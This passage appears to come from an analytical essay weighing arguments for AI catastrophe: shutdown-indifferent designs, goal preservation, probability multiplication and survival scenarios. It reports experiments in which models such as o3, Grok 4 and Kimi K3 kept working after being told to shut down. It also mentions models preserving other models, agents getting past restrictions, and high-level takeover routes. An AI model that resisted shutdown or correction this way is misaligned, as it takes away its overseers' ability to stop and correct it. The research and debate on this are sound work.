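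The design may be a counterexample to the engineering claim, and it doesn't depend on the AI having good goals. An AI built this way whose goal was to make paperclips would make more of them if it ran for longer, so the usefulness claim would still be true of it, but it wouldn't give up anything to stay on.

One objection is that a clever AI would get rid of its incomplete preferences because they allow others to exploit it. Someone with a scoop of mint with chocolate chips might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off than when they started. Thornley replies that the AI can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, for example by never accepting plain mint after giving up the better version. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices matter in this way, but that is no obstacle for engineers, who only need an AI that does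 it.

Thorstad objects that the design would make AI less useful. In Cullen and colleagues' simplest experiments, an agent collects coins on a grid and can press a button to get more time. If it can collect one coin in a short run and 100 in a long one, an ordinary agent takes the extra time and gets 100, while one with Thornley's preferences picks a length at random and averages 50.5. Thornley argues that these agents would be more useful in practice than in this example, because they act like people who are certain they can't affect when they will die, and such people can still work hard. If he is wrong, companies might refuse to use the design, which would be bad but is a different problem from having no design to use.

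Yudkowsky would presumably reply, as in item 24, that a disposition trained into weak systems will fail in a much smarter one. Thornley thinks a simple disposition is easier to instil than a full set of human values, but nobody has tested this one on an AI able to defeat humanity. The disposition also covers only part of corrigibility, because an AI that doesn't care how long it runs could still deceive its developers or seize resources to make paperclips, and might take away people's ability to switch it off in the process.

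Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose a more direct approach in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), which is to make shutdown the AI's goal. If such an AI learned to escape its developers' control, it would have no reason to conquer the world, because it could turn itself off. The 2015 paper on corrigibility had objected that such an AI would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious. It could be serious if the AI found that the quickest way to get switched off was to do something terrible, though its operators could end the danger by shutting it down.

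Getting work out of such an AI is harder. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design in which every state except shutdown has a negative reward. If each step is worth −1 and later rewards count for 10% less at every step, running forever is worth −10 and shutdown is worth 0, so the agent turns itself off at once. The paper calls this agent "fairly safe" but "not very useful". Developers could make shutdown available only after the AI had done its work, but then the AI would have a reason to cheat.

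### Whether a rational AI would protect its goals

Correcting an AI often means changing its goals rather than switching it off. Omohundro and Bostrom expected AIs to resist goal changes too. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent could let its goals change without failing at instrumental rationality, the skill of taking suitable means to one's ends.

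Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a certain button on the first day, and she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, but by then she no longer has the goal, so she isn't neglecting it. Southan and colleagues conclude that she is never instrumentally irrational.

Critics answer that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and knows she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that keeping a goal is unlike other means, because someone who gives up a goal no longer has it when it goes unachieved. But skipping a necessary step seems irrational in itself, whether or not Marian will mind the result later.

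The critics' answer is more convincing for the AIs that pessimists have in mind. Suppose an AI expects a million paperclips if it keeps its present goal and ten if it lets developers change that goal. If it compares the two futures by counting paperclips, it will resist the change. It would be indifferent only if it judged each future by the goal it would have in that future. But then it would also have a reason to give itself a goal that it had already achieved, so it would do its work poorly.

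Southan has accepted that it is plausible companies will build AIs that judge the future by their present goals, and says the paper disputes only the claim that rationality *requires* any agent to protect its goals. Given this objection, pessimists can't infer resistance to correction from intelligence alone, and have to argue that training will produce AIs that resist it. Even if training does produce such AIs, this would support the resistance claim but would not settle the engineering claim.

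### What models do when told to stop

Thorstad describes the best-known test of shutdown resistance, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. They gave 13 leading models a series of math problems and told each model partway through that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept answering between 88% and 95% of the time.

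The models had no instruction to accept shutdown, so they may have treated finishing the task as required. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction covered shutdowns that interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when the researchers wrote that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

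These results illustrate the usefulness claim and give the resistance claim some support, at least for a few models with an unfinished task. They count somewhat against the engineering claim, since one sentence stopped GPT-5 from resisting. Thorstad adds that no model was doing anything harmful, and that most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted anything other than going straight to shutdown as a failure, including a last attempt to submit answers. Over 1,000 runs, the model complied 7% of the time without instructions about shutdown and 84% of the time when told in advance to allow it. Once the researchers made clear that shutdown mattered more than the math, it complied every time, even when they told it that they would wipe it and replace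 it with a newer model. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini.

The researchers concluded that the models were confused about their priorities and showed no clear drive to survive. Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. A perfect record over 1,000 runs is reassuring, but a model that resisted once in every 1,000 runs on average would still have about a 37% chance of achieving it.

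One commenter rejected confusion as the explanation and argued that the models had worked out that staying on would help with their task. On this view, they stopped acting on that reasoning only because they cared more about following instructions. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful thing that might help an AI, and longer training on hard tasks may strengthen this kind of reasoning. One of the researchers replied that wanting to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the experiment gives little evidence of such a tendency. The commenter is right that an AI can resist shutdown without a separate survival instinct. But models that put instructions ahead of finishing the task are a problem for the engineering claim, unless that priority disappears in more capable systems.

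Later tests used more realistic work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests, in six different wordings, into 150 recorded programming tasks and sessions, and tested seven models a total of 63,000 times. A model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its operator. Models failed to comply 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the source of the tasks. The study also tested unsigned requests, and fake requests hidden in a file that the model read during its work. The table shows the results for one set of tasks, carried out through the command line.

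| Model | Didn't stop, signature available | Didn't stop, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

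Much of what looks like resistance in the unsigned tests may be reasonable caution. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests, but it also ignored almost all the fake ones, and it always stopped when it could check the signature. On these tasks, the most common reason models gave for carrying on was that the request looked suspicious.

In recorded sessions with real developers, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, which makes those refusals harder to excuse. Models often responded that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When told to stop because it had used 95% of its budget, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This is a small-scale example of the coffee argument, and it supports a modest version of the resistance claim. The best models' low failure rates count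 against the engineering claim, at least for present systems.

Models may also resist shutdown for reasons unrelated to their tasks. Fortune (2026) reported in April on University of California research in which models acted to preserve *other* models. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating how people protect one another or have a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, this is evidence for the resistance claim but not for instrumental convergence, since saving another model needn't advance any of the first model's goals.

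In the summer of 2026, AI agents inside OpenAI got past their restrictions, which shows that restrictions can also fail outside tests. But getting past a restriction is different from refusing a clear order to stop.

Yudkowsky could accept all of these low rates, because he expects the most dangerous reasoning to appear only in much more intelligent systems. The Palisade results are consistent with this, since the most capable models resisted most. But in Biyani and colleagues' tests, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol almost always obeyed signed requests, and the comparatively small Qwen model did worst. Neither set of results settles what a superintelligence would do, because an AI waiting until it could win would also obey in a test.

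## How near-certainty is reached from the separate steps

If a prediction of catastrophe depends on several steps, each step has to be more certain than the prediction. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog used this point against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a review that Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, has answered at length. If there are five stages and a 90% chance of things going wrong at each, the chance that they go wrong at all five is only

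0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

To reach 95% overall, each of the five stages needs a probability of about 99%, because 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. Yudkowsky's 99.5% requires about 99.9% at each stage. The probabilities don't have to be equal, but the conclusion can't be more certain than the least certain step it needs. For example, someone who is 80% sure that a superintelligence able to take power would do so can be at most 80% sure that it will take power.

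Being 99% sure of a step is different from believing that 99% of AI systems will behave in some way. You could be 99% sure that at least one AI in a thousand would try to take over, or only 60% sure that all of them would. A convergence claim that covers only a small share of AI systems can therefore still support a confident prediction of catastrophe, if a few systems are enough to cause it.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it will almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. If the premises are equally probable, each needs a probability of about 98.3% for all three to reach 95% together. The second premise is close to the near-universal claim, because it covers whatever superintelligence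 somebody builds.

Harms objects that the book argues that everyone will die, not that its readers should be more than 90% sure of it. According to Harms, the authors are so pessimistic because they spent many years looking for solutions and found none, and a non-expert reader would be mistaken to become equally pessimistic after one short book. This is a reasonable defense of the book, but it means much of the authors' confidence comes from experience that readers can't examine.

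### One attempt among many systems

Carlsmith's fourth premise is only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways. Suppose companies build 60 powerful systems, each with an independent 5% chance of trying to take over. The chance that at least one tries is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

On average, 57 of the 60 would never try, so the near-universal claim would be false, but at least one attempt would still be almost certain. Harms similarly argues, without numbers, that even if the vast majority of superintelligences were aligned, a single "power-hungry rogue" might win by threatening humanity with a weapon that could kill all organic life. Harms's examples include mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules.

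The calculation assumes that the systems choose independently. If all 60 would make the same choice, the chance of an attempt would stay at 5%, and adding more systems would not raise it.

Real systems would fall in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that ordinary training reliably makes AIs unwilling to take over, and that otherwise each system has an independent 5% chance of trying. Sixty systems then give about an 86% chance of an attempt, and no number of systems can raise it above 90%. Adding systems reduces the chance that none of them happens to try, but not the chance that the theory behind the prediction is wrong. Most of the disagreement about AI motives is over whether that theory is right. If training corrects goals better than Yudkowsky thinks, for example, it probably does so at every company.

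A takeover attempt also has to succeed. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the risk per system falls from 5% to 0.5%, and 60 systems give only a 26% chance of a takeover. Getting back to 95% would take about 600 systems, even if people learned nothing from the failures. Carlsmith thinks people might learn a good deal. He finds it plausible that AIs will steal money or seize infrastructure, and that people will contain these failures and respond with recalls, laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents, for instance, led the United States to use much less nuclear power.

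He also says this could go wrong if AI improves too quickly for anyone to react, or if safer methods make AI less useful, causing careful companies to fall behind. One reader of Soares's comments on Carlsmith's report was struck by the example of the coronavirus, a trillion-dollar warning that governments responded to badly.

Finally, the other 57 systems would have to fail to stop the attack. This is plausible if attacking is much easier than defending, as with a plague that spreads before anyone can make a vaccine. But if defense is feasible, independence also helps us, because it makes it very likely that many capable AIs would not want to join the attack. They still might not protect us, since an AI that doesn't want to take over may also have no interest in preventing a takeover.

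Anyone who relies on large numbers of systems can therefore make a weaker claim about what AIs want, but needs a stronger one about how easily a single AI could win. Assuming that the systems are independent also fits poorly with the arguments of Yudkowsky and Bensinger, who expect practically every superintelligence to be indifferent to people for the same reasons. One system is enough if they are right, while a mistake in those reasons may make them wrong about all 60.

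### Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | A main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful, agentic AI becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | Progress might be slower |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Specialized systems that aren't agents might do the work |
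| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking might go a long way |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures would give warning |
| 5. This grows until humanity has lost all its power | 40% | $1 trillion of damage is far from total defeat |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AIs might create a good future |

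Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith called this estimate unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and more extreme inputs gave anything from 0.1% to 40%. In May 2022, he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith gave premise 4 only 65% mostly because of warnings, the limits of the systems and people's incentives to avoid damaging mistakes, rather than doubts about instrumental convergence. In a March 2022 talk, he stated a very strong version of that hypothesis, that if a system's misaligned goals show in its behavior in some situation, it will probably seek power there too. He called this an important part of the story, said there was a lot to question about it, and moved on.

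Carlsmith's total would rise only to about 20% if it were certain that alignment is hard (premise 3) and that misaligned systems seek power on a large scale (premise 4). It would rise to 49% if it were also certain that those systems win (premise 5). Most of the remaining doubt would be about whether anyone builds such AI by 2070, and making premises 1 and 2 certain would remove that doubt and raise the total to 95%. Carlsmith's argument can therefore support near-certainty about what happens once somebody builds the AI, but only if premises 3, 4 and 5 are all nearly certain.

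Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* uses the shorter argument from Carlsmith's appendix, which has three premises: the relevant kind of AI becomes feasible by 2070, aligning it is much harder than building a misaligned system that is still attractive to deploy, and misaligned systems then disempower humanity. Carlsmith had given these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%, and said that even this seemed a bit low.

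Timing explains little of the gap. If the first premise is true, Carlsmith's chance of catastrophe is 7% and Soares's is 90%.

Soares also objected to the method. Yudkowsky calls the mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. According to Harms, people make it when they don't raise their estimates for later stages enough after assuming the earlier ones have happened, ignore other routes to the same result, or give every stage a middling probability. Six stages at 50% each multiply to less than 2%, whatever the topic. Harms accuses the blogger Bentham's Bulldog of all three errors. Bentham's Bulldog had given the five stages probabilities of 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, which multiply to 2.6%.

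The method can exaggerate danger just as easily. Harms points out that if you assume humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next 100 years, you get a 63% chance that it kills everyone within the century, even if you know nothing in particular about most of those years.

The objection about updating is a good one. A politician who wins the first three rounds of a nomination contest is probably a strong candidate, and so more likely to win the rest. Similarly, suppose there is an even chance that Yudkowsky's general picture of AI is right. If it is right, each of five steps has a probability of 99%, and if it is wrong, each has a probability of 50%. The average for each step is 74.5%, and multiplying five of these averages gives 23%. But the true chance that all five hold is

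0.5 × 0.99⁵ + 0.5 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.49.

In this example, the fallacy halves the estimate. Correcting it only raises the estimate to about the probability that Yudkowsky's picture is right. Even if that picture made every step certain, you would have to be about 95% sure of it to be 95% sure of catastrophe.

Carlsmith had already tried to avoid this error by rewriting his argument with fewer premises. In his replies to Soares, he agrees that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general" could make the premises correlated, but he sees little reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives or how well society responds. He adds that some arguments do need several things to be true, and that a low probability can then be fair, as it is for a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them.

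### Whether the routes to disaster are separate

Soares thinks Carlsmith multiplied probabilities for the wrong outcome, because survival is what requires many things to go right. As an example, he supposes that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, fairly easy alignment and a competent research culture. Someone might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. He says these aren't his own numbers.

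Carlsmith answers that this depends on whether humanity really needs all three. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition was missing, the total chance of survival would be

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3 ≈ 0.46.

The chance of catastrophe would fall from 77.5% to 54%. So a long list of things that could go wrong supports near-certainty only if almost any one of them would be fatal.

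Bensinger also relies on Soares's view, writing in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that there are "many paths leading to disaster for every path leading to utopia". He quotes a listener who thought this explained why Yudkowsky and an interviewer had talked past each other. In the listener's account, the interviewer saw human extinction as a chain that could break at any link, while Yudkowsky saw human survival that way.

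Soares names hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, manipulation of human minds and unknown tricks of physics as ways for an AI to win, and thinks they are easily sufficient for his argument. Having several ways to carry out a takeover makes an attempt more likely to succeed, but they all depend on the AI having a reason to attempt one, and none of them provides that reason.

Suppose there are ten independent ways to take over, each with a 50% chance of working. At least one works with a probability of 99.9%. But if there is only a 70% chance that the AI would want to take over, the total is

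0.7 × 0.999 ≈ 0.70.

The same applies if the routes are different wrong goals, such as paperclips, staples or a high score, because each leads to catastrophe only if taking over is the AI's best way to achieve it. Bensinger makes one such claim in his summary of the core concern, where he writes that AIs with unintended goals "tend to have instrumental subgoals like 'control all resources'". If that tendency is weaker than he thinks, most of his routes become less likely at once.

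Carlsmith's replies to Soares support this reading. He doesn't think his premises miss many separate routes to catastrophe, because nearly every story in which power-seeking AI causes one involves strong incentives to build the systems and a hard alignment problem. The main exceptions he can think of are that somebody builds such a system out of curiosity or releases it by accident, or that alignment is easy and people fail anyway. Soares mostly had accidental release in mind when he said there were other scenarios, and an AI released by accident would still need a reason to take power.

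Soares also acknowledges that at least one discovery would block many of the routes at once. Carlsmith asked whether an AI could design nanotechnology by something like a fixed routine, much as squirrels evolved to store nuts without planning for the winter in other ways. The usual argument from instrumental convergence wouldn't apply to such a system. Soares agreed that if this could produce technology able to save the world, it would be the best way he currently knows to do so. He doesn't expect it to work, because he thinks the world is so detailed that an AI has to direct its thinking toward its goal. He compares a working plan made any other way to an accurate picture of a maze drawn by someone who never looked at it.

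Some routes to catastrophe don't involve power-seeking AI. Harms mentions people who use an obedient superintelligence to build a bioweapon, and competition that gradually pushes humans out of power. Bentham's Bulldog gives misuse a probability of 8%. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an "accumulative" path, in which AI slowly weakens economies and political institutions until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

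These other routes do add to the risk, but they would have to be very likely to produce near-certainty. If the chance of a takeover by power-seeking AI were 70%, independent routes would need a combined probability of about 83% to raise the total to 95%. Someone that sure of the other routes would hardly need instrumental convergence to expect catastrophe. The writers who are nearly certain of catastrophe don't argue this way.

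### Ways for humanity to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They take a simple argument that AI will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity, and ask how either premise could fail. They find four main ways:

- *Technical plateau:* scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming powerful enough.
- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research.
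- *Alignment:* powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- *Oversight:* people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

Cappelen and colleagues compare the ways humanity could survive to slices of Swiss cheese. Humanity dies only if the danger passes through a hole in every slice. Like Carlsmith, they treat catastrophe as the outcome that needs several things to happen, but they share some of Soares's pessimism about each slice. The table shows some of the estimates they try out. Each probability assumes that the earlier ways of surviving have failed.

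| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Even the pessimist is far from certain of catastrophe. For catastrophe to be 95% likely, each of the four ways of surviving would need a probability of about 1.3% or less. Yudkowsky and Soares can ignore two of them, the plateaus, when they predict what happens *if* somebody builds superintelligence. The other two, alignment and oversight, would then each need a probability of about 2.5% or less.

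*AI Survival Stories* defines the destruction of humanity as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Under this definition, an AI that ran the government but left people free in their private lives would not have destroyed humanity, so survival is somewhat easier than it would be if any permanent loss of political control counted as a catastrophe.

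Dung pointed out in a commentary that there may be other ways to survive, so the method gives an upper bound on the risk. Carlsmith's estimate is a lower bound, because there may be other ways to die. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept Dung's point in principle but doubt that it changes much. If you know the usual reasons a friend might miss your party, such as illness or a canceled babysitter, you can estimate fairly well how likely they are to come without listing every reason.

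Dung's main example is a world with many superintelligences, in which aligned ones restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth way to survive. In their simplest model, aligned and misaligned AIs bargain and divide the world's resources in proportion to their numbers. If half are aligned, humanity gets half the resources, whereas with a single superintelligence it would have had an even chance of getting all or none of them. They warn that the AIs might fight instead, that the misaligned ones might easily kill us anyway, or that making an AI safe might also make it weaker.

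### Small risks over thousands of years

Cappelen and colleagues are most pessimistic about oversight, partly because they look thousands of years ahead. Human overseers make mistakes and off switches break. If the risk of destruction were 0.1% every year for 3,000 years, the chance that it eventually happened would be

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A tiny annual risk can also add up to near-certainty, without any claim that most AIs would take over, but only if the risk persists. If it started at 0.1% a year and halved every decade, the total would never exceed about 1.5%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety and danger will not increase at the same rate, so there will be periods when AI abilities advance faster than the safeguards. They also expect developers to use any extra safety margin to build more powerful systems, which would keep the risk from fading.

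This may be right, but it doesn't support what the high-confidence authors predict. Bensinger expects the first systems that can do science to kill everyone within about five years. A constant annual risk would have to be about 45% to add up to 95% in five years.

### A few percentage points or nearly all of them

Cappelen and colleagues offer several reasons to doubt alignment. Companies will build AIs to serve them against their competitors, AIs will need scarce resources, and existing training methods don't inspire confidence. Another reason is instrumental convergence, for which they cite Bostrom and Omohundro.

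Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, makes much the same objection to this as Thorstad does to Carlsmith. Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues need, but never defend, a much stronger claim, which he calls Instrumental Power Risk: for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is an AI's best way to achieve everything it cares about, even if this destroys humanity.

Svarc also compares AIs to countries, which have conflicting goals and seek power but don't usually set out to destroy everyone else. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries are deterred partly by what rivals could do to them, but people may have no way to deter a superintelligence.

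They are sympathetic to Svarc's point about instrumental convergence and largely concede it, saying that researchers are still investigating how strong the argument is. They suggest strengthening the argument with an assumption about how people treat AIs. If companies keep destroying AIs, replacing them with better models and frustrating most of their goals, the AIs have more reason to rebel. The argument would then require estimates of how likely an AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen.

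But they deny that they need Instrumental Power Risk. They claimed only that nobody should be as confident of success as their strong optimist, not that alignment would almost certainly fail. Instrumental convergence supports that claim even if it only "shaves a few percentage points" off the probability of success.

This is a good reply for people who think the risk is around 5%. If the three estimates are 90%, 50% and 50%, the chance of catastrophic misalignment is 22.5%. If oversight then fails half the time, the chance that extremely powerful AI destroys humanity is about 11%, which is high enough to worry about.

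The same estimates are far too low to support a 95% risk. Even if oversight were certain to fail, alignment would have to fail at least 95% of the time. The other reasons for pessimism might account for some of that failure rate, but conflicting goals and poor training methods don't lead to destruction unless the AIs also have enough reason to take power. Even Instrumental Power Risk might not be enough, because it covers a wide range of goals but not all of them, and training could still give AIs goals outside that range more than 5% of the time.
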